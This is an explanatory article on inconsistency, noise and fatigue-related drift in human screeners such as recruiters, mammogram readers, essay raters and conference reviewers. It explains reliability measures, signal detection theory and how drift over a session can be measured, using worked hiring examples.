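# Inconsistency and fatigue in human screeners, and their effect on who is selected

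## What does a screener do, and how can the screener's judgement change?

Screening is the stage of a selection process at which one person, the screener, goes through many candidates or cases one after another and decides which go forward. Recruiters screen job applications, admissions officers screen student files, and radiologists screen breast X-rays. The judgements are quick and repetitive, and a screener may make a hundred or more in one session, so the same file might be judged differently at the end of the session than at the beginning.

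Suppose a recruiter has 120 applications for an opening, reads each for about a minute and passes six on to the next stage. The numbers 120 and six come from the main hiring simulations in *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023). The paper also reports a study of hiring at a large European company, where human-resources officers aimed to spend a minute on each application. The recruiter needs about two hours to read all 120 without a break. An unbroken run like this is a session, and an application's session position is its place in that run. If the recruiter goes to lunch after the 60th application, the 61st has session position 1. A computer log shows only that nobody entered a decision for ten or twenty minutes, so researchers have to decide how long a pause must be to count as a break.

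The officers at the European company chose their own reading order from the sorting fields in the hiring software, such as the candidate's last name. Some searched the whole pool, while others stopped once they had enough people who met the minimum requirements. The recruiter in the example reads all 120 candidates in an order (the initial screening order) that has nothing to do with how good they are.

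A pile of that size is ordinary in 2026, at least for graduate jobs in Britain. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) surveys British firms that recruit students and school leavers. ISE (2026) covered 155 employers and more than 1.7 million applications, and reported averages of 141 applications per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship. At a minute each, the applications for one graduate role would take two hours and 21 minutes to read. ISE's average per graduate vacancy was 38 in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3. Numbers vary widely by sector. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) gives 2025 figures ranging from 69 applications per hire in law to 290 in retail, consumer goods and tourism. Tyler attributes the growth to a weak graduate job market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, AI tools that produce CVs and cover letters quickly, and employers' own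 efforts to widen access.

These figures need some care because popular graduate schemes are not typical vacancies, and the averages that recruiting-software firms publish depend heavily on whose vacancies they count. HR Dive (2026) reported one firm's average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, while *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*, a press release in BioSpectrum Jobs, gives another firm's average as 31 applicants per open role. Humans also do not read every application. Tyler describes employers who now put online tests first and use an automatic threshold to decide who proceeds. Still, screeners who do read applications have more to read than recruiters had twenty years ago.

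### Two ways to get it wrong

Each candidate has a true suitability, meaning how well they would do the job. Nobody can observe it at this stage. The recruiter gives each candidate a score, which may be a number on a form or just an impression, and the candidate passes if the score reaches the bar. In this example, true suitability and score are both on a scale from 0 to 100, the bar is 70, and six of the 120 candidates are suitable, meaning their true suitability is 70 or more.

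The recruiter can pass someone unsuitable, which is a false positive, or reject someone suitable, which is a false negative. With six places and six suitable people, every false positive takes a place from a suitable candidate. Suppose the recruiter passes four of the six suitable people and two others. That makes two errors of each type and 116 correct decisions out of 120, or 97%. Rejecting everyone would be correct 95% of the time, because so few applicants are suitable. Despite the 97% accuracy, a third of the people who went forward were unsuitable, and a third of the suitable people were rejected.

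The overall share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a screener when few candidates should pass, so researchers prefer to describe a screener by criterion and sensitivity. The criterion is how much evidence the screener requires before saying yes, and sensitivity is how well the screener tells suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, whatever the criterion. Raising the criterion without improving sensitivity reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

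The two errors also differ in whether the employer discovers them. An interviewer will probably notice the two unsuitable candidates, but the employer never learns that the two the recruiter turned away were suitable.

### Four things that can move a score

People who complain that screeners are "inconsistent" or "tired" may mean any of four things. A single example application is enough to show the differences. Its true suitability is 72, so it should narrowly clear the bar of 70.

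A constant bias shifts the score by the same amount wherever the application falls in the pile. If the recruiter takes five points off any CV with a career gap, and this CV has one, it scores 67 at position 1 and 67 at position 101. It fails both times, and it would fail again tomorrow. (Five points off everybody would leave the ranking of the candidates as it was, and would do harm only because the bar stays at 70.)

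The recruiter's scores can also vary at random. If the recruiter read the application afresh on four different days, the scores might be 69, 75, 70 and 74. They average 72, so there is no bias, but the candidate fails on one day in four. This variation between one person's judgements of the same item on different occasions is called occasion noise, and even a fully rested screener has it.

Drift is a systematic change in the screener's judgement with position in the session. If the recruiter becomes one point stricter for every twenty applications already read, the application that scores 72 at position 1 would score 67 at position 101. Drift can also change the size of the errors without changing their average. If the recruiter's scores are within one point of the truth at the start and within eight points near the end, the recruiter is less reliable with late candidates but no harsher on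 average. Even so, the application that was safe at position 1 is at risk of rejection near the end. Alvarez and colleagues model both forms of drift, as falling scores and as growing random error.

The last of the four is a sequence effect, in which earlier candidates, or the decisions on them, influence the screener's judgement of the current one. At any point in the session, the application might score 75 straight after a very weak one and 69 straight after an outstanding one. Alvarez and colleagues cite work with a college's admissions officers in which the same applicant did better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones.

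As a first approximation the pieces add up:

score = true suitability + constant bias + drift + sequence effect + random error

With the numbers above and a random error of +2, an application with a career gap that comes up at position 101, behind a hopeless one, scores 72 − 5 − 5 + 3 + 2 = 67. The recruiter and anyone who later audits the decision see only the 67, and they cannot work out the parts from one score. The parts still matter because the bias lowers the score of every candidate with a career gap, while drift lowers the scores of whoever comes late. If the recruiter always sorts by last name, drift hurts the same people from one vacancy to the next.

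### Tiredness is a state, drift is a pattern

Drift in a screener's decisions is not enough to show that the screener is tired, although the term "decision fatigue" suggests that it is. The term refers to the hypothesis that making many decisions leads people to decide with less effort or less well, but writers use it for both a pattern in decisions and a condition of the person. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, define it as the pattern, "a gradual shift toward decisions that are less cognitively effortful". *Decision fatigue experience of front-line nurses*, an interview study with 14 nurses in the Chinese province of Jilin, uses it for the condition, "a state of fatigue alongside impaired cognitive processing". Researchers can look for the pattern in a log of decisions, but to establish the condition they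 would have to ask the person or measure something other than the decisions.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the idea of decision fatigue. Hard decisions take mental effort, and prolonged effort brings on tiredness, boredom and sometimes frustration. Tired people then become less willing to exert themselves, and fall back on rules of thumb and easy options. These assumptions are plausible, but the last may not always hold, because someone who feels tired may still push on and do the job properly.

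There is good evidence that drift can occur without any loss of accuracy. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England as they read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of more than a million women. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, but 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break. The average time they spent on each woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55. The rate at which they found cancers did not measurably change, and false alarms fell, so the lower recall rate and faster reading are not enough to show that the experts were exhausted. Recall rates were also highest after the longest breaks, when the experts should have been freshest.

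Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts grew more reluctant to recall and ended each search sooner, but became no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They do not rule out other explanations. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) sorted 2.9 million readings in Norway by position in the batch, with slightly less reassuring results. Over the first hundred cases, false alarms fell by 19%, but cancers found also fell by about 5%.

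A recruiter's judgement can drift for reasons other than fatigue. The recruiter reads the first ten applications without knowing what the rest are like. By the fortieth, the recruiter has learned that nearly everyone has a good degree and an internship, so a CV that looked impressive when read third now looks average. This learning makes the later judgements better informed than the early ones. The recruiter could also speed up because of growing confidence or a meeting at noon.

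A pass rate can fall without any change in the recruiter. If keen, well-prepared candidates apply early and the recruiter reads in order of arrival, fewer people will pass towards the end even though the recruiter's standard is the same. Andersson and colleagues raise this concern about much of the published work on decision fatigue, where someone set the order of the cases in advance and may have had reasons for it.

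Andersson and colleagues' own study comes close to the opposite case, in which screeners tire but their judgement does not drift. They studied specialised nurses on 1177, the Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift, during the hours when both were taking calls. They also compared calls before and after breaks. If tiredness shaped the decisions, nurses who had worked longer should have given their own most common rating more often and rated calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable under no difference as under the predicted effect. The study did not measure how tired the nurses felt, so the result is about hours and workload, and tiredness is a reasonable guess.

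### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the evidence comes from recruiters at work. Alvarez and colleagues learned from a real company how its officers searched, but they simulated the fatigue. The field data come mostly from admissions, grading, courts, medical triage and scan reading, which differ from hiring in ways that limit how far the findings apply to it.

Scan reading is the closest match to the recruiter's work in pace. The English experts took a median of 36 seconds per woman, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* gives a median of 25 seconds for Norway, against the recruiter's minute. The protocol of the English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes batches of 30 to 50 women and work that is skilled, pressured and repetitive but often not intellectually demanding, which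 many recruiters would recognise. But the target is rarer in scan reading, and a miss is far more serious. About one woman in a hundred in the English data had a cancer that came to light at screening or in the next three years, whereas the recruiter passes one candidate in twenty. Researchers can also count both types of error in scan reading, because biopsies settle most of the recalls and cancer registries reveal most of the misses. They can therefore tell whether a drifting reader is getting worse or only stricter.

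Screeners in hiring, admissions and parole usually cannot tell which of their decisions were mistaken. An employer sees how the people it hired turn out, a college sees its students' grades, and a parole board may learn which released prisoners reoffend, but nobody observes how the rejected would have done. The best-known court study, as Andersson and colleagues summarise it, found judges much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break, though critics have argued that it overstated the effect. Even if the effect were as large as reported, it would not show which decisions were wrong. The judges may have been too harsh before lunch, keeping prisoners locked up unnecessarily, or too lenient after it, putting the public at risk. Parole also differs from screening tasks that involve searching for rare targets.

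Grading has lower stakes per item and no rare target, since every piece of work gets a mark. Researchers can compare a mark with a second marker's, but the second mark is another opinion, not the truth. Telephone triage can be a matter of life and death, and a patient's later illness could in principle show whether the nurse was right. However, Andersson and colleagues tested whether the nurses' ratings shifted, not whether they were correct. Their finding is therefore evidence against drift in the average rating, but weaker evidence on whether individual mistakes became more common.

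## How consistent are screeners apart from any effect of time?

A drift of a few points matters much less if a screener's scores vary widely anyway. Before looking for drift, it therefore helps to know how much two readings of the same file differ for reasons unrelated to session position. Researchers can measure agreement between screeners (inter-rater reliability) by giving one file to two screeners. They can measure a screener's agreement with themselves (test-retest reliability) by giving that screener the same file twice, preferably unannounced. Studies that compare screeners are common, but few repeat a file, perhaps because a screener who recognises it may repeat the earlier answer.

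### What a reliability coefficient measures

Researchers usually report agreement as a reliability coefficient, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between candidates:

reliability = variance between candidates ÷ (variance between candidates + variance from noise)

Suppose the recruiter with 120 applications scores them from 0 to 100, and that the candidates' true suitability and the noise in a single reading each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Both variances are 100, so the reliability is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50. Two recruiters' scores for the same application will then differ by about 11 points on average. If each scores a different application, their scores will differ by only about 16 points. Averaging two recruiters' scores for each application halves the noise variance and raises the reliability to 100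 ÷ 150 = 0.67.

Nobody can observe true suitability, so in practice the top of the fraction measures whatever the screeners agree on. If every recruiter in a firm wrongly marks down applicants with career gaps, that shared mistake raises the coefficient.

The coefficient also depends on the pool of applicants. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports a reliability of 0.54 for ratings in the first phase of a competition but 0.25 in the second, which only about a third of the applicants reached. The remaining applicants were probably more alike, which shrinks the numerator of the coefficient, and the second phase also covered different things, so the reviewers did not necessarily become worse.

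The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading for yes-or-no decisions. Two recruiters who each pass 5% of applicants at random will agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because both said no. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree on everything.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) popularised dividing this unwanted variation into three parts. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one recruiter scores everybody five points lower than a colleague does. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two recruiters may be equally strict overall, but one favours candidates with unusual careers and the other favours candidates with good degrees. Occasion noise is the variation in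 one person's judgement of the same case from one reading to the next.

Level noise can arise even among recruiters with the same standards. In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) point out that when an organisation splits a large pool among several evaluators, each sees only a small part of it and may get a poor sense of the typical applicant.

In the worked example, suppose the noise variance of 100 consists of 20 from level noise, 50 from pattern noise and 30 from occasion noise. When one recruiter reads the whole pile twice, that recruiter's strictness and tastes are the same both times, and only the occasion noise changes. The two sets of scores will correlate at 150 ÷ 180 = 0.83, and two readings of one file will differ by about 6 points on average. Scores from two different recruiters will correlate at only 100 ÷ 180 = 0.56. (Level noise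 drops out of both sums because a correlation ignores a constant gap between two sets of scores.)

If each screener reads each file only once, researchers cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. If screeners reread files at different points in a session, the estimate of occasion noise will include any drift.

### Applications, résumés and interviews

Highhouse and Brooks (2023), in *Improving Workplace Judgments by Reducing Noise*, trace the discovery of unreliable judgement in personnel selection back nearly a hundred years.

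Some of the best data on real applications come from Spokane Public Schools in Washington State, where officials at each school score applicants for teaching jobs from their written materials. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* (Martinková, Goldhaber and Erosheva, 2018) analysed 3,474 ratings of 1,090 applicants by 137 raters. For most of the period, raters scored nine criteria worth up to 54 points in total, and schools used the total to choose whom to interview. The reliability of a single rating was 0.51 for applicants who had already taught or trained in the district and 0.42 for outsiders. The standard error of a rating was 5.5 points for insiders and 6.1 for outsiders, both larger than the four-point gap between the two groups' average scores. Averaging the scores of three raters would raise reliability to 0.76 for insiders and 0.68 for outsiders.

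In a model of all the ratings together, about 46% of the variance came from the applicants, the schools and the match between them. About 20% was level noise. The remaining 35% or so included pattern noise and occasion noise, which Martinková and colleagues could not separate because raters seldom scored the same applicant twice.

The Spokane raters had a detailed scoring guide. A study by interviewing.io, a company that runs mock interviews for software engineers, suggests that recruiters who skim résumés agree less. Lerner and Bergman's *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes* reports on 76 technical recruiters who each judged about 30 engineers' résumés, taking a median of 31 seconds per résumé. Two recruiters gave the same yes-or-no answer on the same résumé 64% of the time. The recruiters said yes to 62% of résumés, so random answers at that rate would have matched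 53% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.24. The recruiters also estimated each engineer's chance of passing a technical interview, and two estimates for the same engineer differed by 41 percentage points on average. They were judging for a type of role rather than an actual vacancy, which may have lowered their agreement.

Kickresume, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found better agreement when it gave six recruiters the same 100 pairings of a résumé with a job advertisement. Kappa averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, depending on which two recruiters were compared.

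Kickresume then showed recruiters some pairs that they had already judged, without telling them. The recruiters were consistent about unsuitable candidates, but only 40% of the candidates they judged suitable got a yes both times. The company adds that a good candidate has about a 70% chance of an interview, which makes sense if the 40% refers to candidates who got at least one yes. In that case, a recruiter who had said yes once would say yes again about 57% of the time. The design is close to ideal for testing occasion noise in hiring, but the evidence is weak because only six recruiters took part and Kickresume does not give the number of repeated pairs or the time between judgments.

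Better-documented evidence on repeated judgements comes from less closely related research. In policy-capturing studies, people judge a series of profiles so that researchers can work out how much weight the judges give each feature. Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, found an average test-retest reliability of 0.78, close to the 0.83 in the worked example. However, only 164 of the 955 studies they examined reported a figure, and short, tidy profiles are probably easier to judge consistently than real applications. Ashton (2000) reviewed test-retest studies of professional judgement, including some in human resources, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

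Interviews have been studied more. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis of 125 coefficients covering 32,428 people, gives a mean reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sit on the same panel, but 0.44 when they interview the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, whereas separate interviewers hold different conversations, perhaps on different days, so their scores also reflect changes in the candidate. Résumé screening is more like a panel in this respect, because every screener reads the same application.

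Agreement can fall further when the interviewers work for different institutions. *Reliability of Multiple Mini-Interviews and traditional interviews within and between institutions*, a study of five Californian medical schools, compared the scores that the same applicants received at different schools. Reliability between schools was 0.27 for traditional interviews and 0.47 for multiple mini-interviews, which are series of short, separately scored encounters.

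### Two committees, the same papers

The clearest experiments on repeated selection come from academic publishing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper and a more senior researcher who recommended a decision. The work takes weeks, so the results are weak evidence about tiredness within a session, but they are a good guide to how much a careful selection would change if someone repeated it.

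In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment they had run. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they split on the other 43 (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share is uncertain because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers accepted by one committee would have been accepted by the other.

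They also divided the variance in individual reviewers' scores by source. About 46% came from differences in quality that the reviewers agreed on, similar to the applicants' share in Spokane. Level noise, which comes from some reviewers being stricter overall than others, made up only 9%. Most of the disagreement was about particular papers, so adjusting for strictness could not have removed much of it.

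The 2021 experiment was five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1%. Again, about half of the accepted papers (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other committee. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no clear change in consistency. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed more favorable, which may have skewed the comparison.

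Many of the disputed papers were near the borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for recommendations that the committees had marked as open to change, the share of papers on which the committees disagreed fell to 16.0%. They also surveyed the senior committee members responsible for the disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

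The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, about 3% of the total, and agreed on three. This result is more worrying for a recruiter who passes six candidates out of 120, who is also selecting a small share. Choosing papers to showcase may be more subjective than choosing papers to accept, but the reviewers' scores also showed that the committees improved less on chance as the cut-off became stricter.

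These experiments are still the standard reference for noise in conference reviewing. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) uses both to calibrate its comparison of ways to organise conference reviews.

### Disagreement is not always error

Two screeners who disagree may each be judging a different quality correctly. *Dedicated Poster Abstracts* includes a study of 103 applications to one residency programme, which trains doctors in a speciality. Two faculty members and two current residents scored every application, spending about half an hour on each. Reliability was 0.93 among scorers at the same level of training, but 0.58 between the two levels. If the faculty were looking for promising specialists and the residents for dependable colleagues, the programme might want both opinions, and would lose useful information by training everyone to give the same score.

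Agreement also doesn't guarantee good choices. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that picked papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They add that if mistakes are inevitable, it may be better for different people to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. The same argument applies to hiring, where a candidate with a career gap has a better chance of being selected somewhere if only some recruiters object to gaps.

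This doesn't justify all of the disagreement. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were predicting the same event, and a 30% and a 71% chance of passing the same interview cannot both be good forecasts. Some of the disagreements at NeurIPS arose because one committee had found a faulty proof, or close earlier work, that the other had missed.

People may not follow their own values either. In *Consistency and Coherence in Hiring Decisions*, Mukherjee and Sehgal (2025) asked 240 employees of an Indian car manufacturer to divide 100 points among four hiring criteria, and later in the same questionnaire to choose between candidates in two invented cases. The employees differed in how they weighted the criteria, and their choices were no more consistent than those of 118 business students with no employer in common. Their choices also did not match the weights they had given. Two invented cases are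 a limited test, but the result suggests that some apparent differences in values are just differences in how people happen to decide.

Occasion noise is the hardest kind of noise to defend, because a recruiter who accepts a file on Monday and rejects the same file on Thursday has probably not changed their mind about what the job needs.

### How small a drift could hide

The recruiter in the earlier example became one point stricter for every twenty applications, so the second half of the pile would score three points lower than the first on average. With the noise in the worked example, chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three points between the halves, even if the applications were in random order. A researcher would need five or six such sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the drift, and nearly fifty if the drift were a third as large. The English mammography study was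 large enough to detect a small fall in recalls.

A drift that size would also have little effect on the overall reliability of the scores. Spread over 120 applications, it adds about 3 to a noise variance of 100, and removing it would raise the reliability of a single reading from 0.49 to 0.50. The added variance grows with the square of the drift, so if the recruiter became three points stricter for every twenty applications, the drift would add about 27, nearly as much as all the occasion noise.

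Even small drift can matter, because it does not average out the way noise does. When two recruiters score the same candidates, their independent errors partly cancel. But if both read the pile in the same order and grow stricter, both give lower scores to the candidates at the end, and averaging does not remove that effect.

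## How can drift over a session be measured?

A recruiter who passes fewer people late in a session may have become stricter, or may have become worse at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The employer would want to know which, because a stricter recruiter needs reminding of the standard, while a less discerning one may need a rest. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two changes separately.

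### Sensitivity and criterion

Each application gives the recruiter an impression of how suitable the candidate is. Impressions are noisy, so suitable candidates produce a range of them. Unsuitable candidates produce a range that is lower on average but overlaps with the first. The simplest version of the theory treats both ranges as bell curves of the same width. The recruiter passes a candidate whenever the impression is above some cut-off. Passing a suitable candidate is a hit, and passing an unsuitable one is a false alarm, or false positive.

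Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them. Both are in standard deviations, and researchers can calculate them from two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Suppose that early in the session the recruiter passes 80% of suitable candidates and 20% of unsuitable ones. The cut-off is then 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the suitable curve and 0.84 above the centre of the unsuitable one, so the centres are 1.68 apart. The cut-off is halfway between them, so c is 0.

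Later in the session, the hit rate has fallen to 69%. The table shows two ways this could have happened. The last column assumes 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable candidates.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Candidates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 100 |
| Later, if the bar rose | 69% | 12% | 1.67 | 0.34 | 81 |
| Later, if sensitivity fell | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 100 |

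The hit rate alone cannot show whether a recruiter has raised the bar or lost sensitivity, because both reduce hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare targets and researchers often report only how many they detect. A higher bar also reduces false alarms, while lower sensitivity increases them. The pass rate is not a reliable guide either, since in the table it falls for the recruiter whose sensitivity is intact and does not change for the one whose sensitivity is much lower.

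Researchers can use the formulas only if they know which candidates were suitable, and this rules out most hiring data. A single session also contains too few errors for a reliable estimate. The recruiter in the first example passed four of six suitable people and two of 114 unsuitable ones, which gives a d' of 2.54. With one false alarm instead of two, d' would be 2.81, and with none the formula gives no finite answer. Researchers therefore have to pool many sessions. Even with the large English mammography dataset, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculated d' and c for only four stretches of the session, the last covering the 91st to the 200th woman.

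Even in a large dataset, if screeners hardly ever give a false alarm to begin with, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, and a stricter standard for saying yes shows up only as fewer hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht conclude that many classic vigilance experiments cannot separate the two explanations. They suggest a task in which experimenters can encourage more yes answers, for example by changing the instructions or rewards, but someone studying a log of real decisions can't do this.

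Screeners may also briefly stop paying attention. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) includes such lapses among the possible reasons for missed targets, alongside changes in sensitivity and criterion. Suppose the recruiter's judgement is as good as ever, but the recruiter skims one application in seven without taking it in and rejects it. Hits fall from 80% to 69% and false alarms from 20% to 17%. The formulas then give a d' of about 1.44 and a c of about 0.22, which looks like a mild loss of sensitivity combined with a slightly higher bar. A change in d' is therefore evidence that something other than the bar may have moved, but it doesn't show what. And if the two bell curves differ in width, moving the bar alone will change the calculated d'.

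### Drift in graded scores

Many screeners give a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then look for drift with a regression, which estimates how much each of several things contributes to the score:

score = b₀ + candidate + screener + b₁ × session position + b₂ × previous score + error

The candidate term is how good the candidate is, and the screener term is how generous the screener generally is. The coefficient b₁ is the drift in the average score. For the recruiter who becomes one point stricter with every twenty applications, it is −0.05. The coefficient b₂ measures sequence effects. If it is −0.1, an application loses three points when the one before it scored 30 points above average. A positive b₂ means that scores shift towards the previous one.

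The candidate term is the hardest to estimate. If only one recruiter reads each application, a low score late in the session could reflect either the recruiter or the candidate. If two recruiters read the same application at different positions in their sessions, researchers can begin to separate the two effects. According to *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, the usual approach to essay scores is a model of this general kind, with a term for each rater and sometimes one for each time period.

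Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, had unusually good data for such a model. Their 146,727 scores came from 88 raters who marked 67,500 essays for an English exam in a Chinese province. A computer distributed the essays at random. Two raters scored each essay, and a third scored it if the first two scores differed by four or more points on the 20-point scale. The model included a term for each essay and each rater, the student's marks on other parts of the exam, and the share of high scores among the rater's previous nine.

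Scores did lean towards the rater's recent ones, but this kind of result is hard to interpret. If a rater is generous for half an hour, the previous nine scores and the current one will all be high, although none of them influenced another. The rater term doesn't correct for this because it represents each rater's generosity as constant. A better test would replace the rater's own previous scores with other people's scores for those nine essays, which the rater's mood cannot affect.

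If a rater's errors change in size over a session but are as often too high as too low, b₁ stays at zero. To detect this drift, researchers check whether the errors left over from the regression get larger with position. Zhao and colleagues found that the spread of these errors did not depend on where an essay came in the rater's sequence.

The size of the errors alone doesn't show whether a recruiter has become stricter or more erratic. A recruiter whose last four scores are each five points too low has become stricter, while one with two scores five points too high and two five points too low has become erratic. The average error, ignoring its sign, is five points in both cases, so researchers need the signed errors as well.

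A regression with one slope for position can also miss drift that helps some candidates and harms others. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) models a judge who scores each candidate by comparison with those seen so far. Suppose a recruiter with no prior knowledge of the pool guesses each candidate's percentile. The recruiter should place the best of the first three applications at about the 75th percentile, because better ones may well follow, and the best of the first 99 at the 99th. Strong candidates therefore score higher if they come late, weak candidates score lower, and the average doesn't change. Researchers can detect this drift by letting the slope vary with the candidate's quality.

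### How testing organisations watch for drift

For decades, companies that mark essays on a large scale have monitored their raters for drift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) defines rater drift as changes in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria, either within a period of scoring or between periods. This definition is broader than the one used here because it includes raters who drift over weeks but not during a session.

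The most direct check is to plant essays that experts have already scored. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes this as a common approach. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes how it was done for an American school test with about 1.7 million students. Planted responses made up 5% of everything the raters scored and looked like the others on screen. Two raters independently scored another 15% of responses. When either check raised doubts about a rater, a supervisor reread some of that rater's work and gave feedback.

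Palermo could directly calculate the error in 644,670 scores from 1,329 raters. On a scale from 0 to 2, the scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.15. Palermo fitted a separate trend for each rater over the days since they began. Accuracy did not change for the raters as a group, but individual raters varied from day to day. A model without individual trends would have missed that variation. Because Palermo measured time in days, these results cannot show whether raters got worse between breaks.

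Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, used planted responses to study the effect of time on task. They compared 72 raters of spoken English under four work schedules with different shift and session lengths. Of about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 had a known correct score, so the researchers could measure errors directly, whereas a study of ordinary scores can only show that the scores changed. Raters on shorter shifts or with shorter sessions were more accurate and consistent on average, and the best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

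An employer could do something similar by planting old applications that several experienced recruiters had already scored, but detecting drift would take many sessions. At a rate of 5%, a session of 120 applications would contain six planted ones. With the noise in the worked example, the difference in average error between the first three and the last three would have a standard error of about seven points, far too large to reveal a three-point drift. Testing companies can use the method because each rater scores thousands of responses. Wang and Pananjady add that full-time GRE graders have seen so many essays that they have a stable sense of the range. Occasional planted essays and feedback are enough to keep their scoring consistent, whereas a recruiter with a new pool has to work out the range while scoring it.

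Where there are no expert scores, testing organisations can estimate severity from overlapping raters. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out in this form:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

The left side of the equation is the log odds that the rater gives score k rather than the score just below it. For a yes-or-no rating with difficulty and threshold at zero, a candidate with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of a yes from a rater with a severity of 0, and a 62% chance if the rater's severity rises to 0.5.

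The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets severity change over time. To test it, the researchers had ten raters score 134 essays over four days, in a different random order for each rater. Nobody knows how much drift a method should find in real raters, so the researchers also recruited five others and told them how to grade. One had to become harsher every day, another had to become more lenient, and a third had to keep changing.

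*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which concerns human reviewers who grade the work of AI systems, recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers. It also notes that if both reviewers' standards shift together, the result looks the same as a change in the work they are grading. The same problem arises when two recruiters read a pile in the same order and grow stricter together.

Another method is to rescore old work and see whether the scores have changed, but the choice of what to rescore can make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which the second score is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the first score was. If the organisation rescores 50 ones and 50 twos, the average stays the same. If it rescores 10 ones and 90 twos, the average falls by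 0.4 and the raters seem harsher. If it rescores 80 ones and 20 twos, the average rises by 0.3 and they seem more lenient.

The same thing would happen to a recruiter who reread only the best applications at the end of the day. With the noise in the worked example, applications that first scored 20 points above average would score about 17 above on a second reading, because luck had raised some of their first scores. Their scores would fall by three points without any drift. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to take the responses that originally received a given score and compare their new scores with second scores from the original period. Luck affects both sets equally, so a remaining difference points to drift.

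### Patterns that look like drift

Most studies of drift use records kept for other purposes. Several ordinary features of work can produce a trend in these records even if no screener's judgement changes.

If different types of cases come at different points in a session, a change in the screener's decisions may reflect the cases rather than drift. A clinic may see its most urgent patients first, and a recruiter who reads applications in order of arrival may see the keenest applicants first. Random order removes this problem on average, since strong candidates are then equally likely to come early or late. In any one session, the best candidates may still fall near the top. Wang and Pananjady note that a single competition has to use one particular order, however fairly it was drawn. Researchers therefore need many sessions, each with a new random order.

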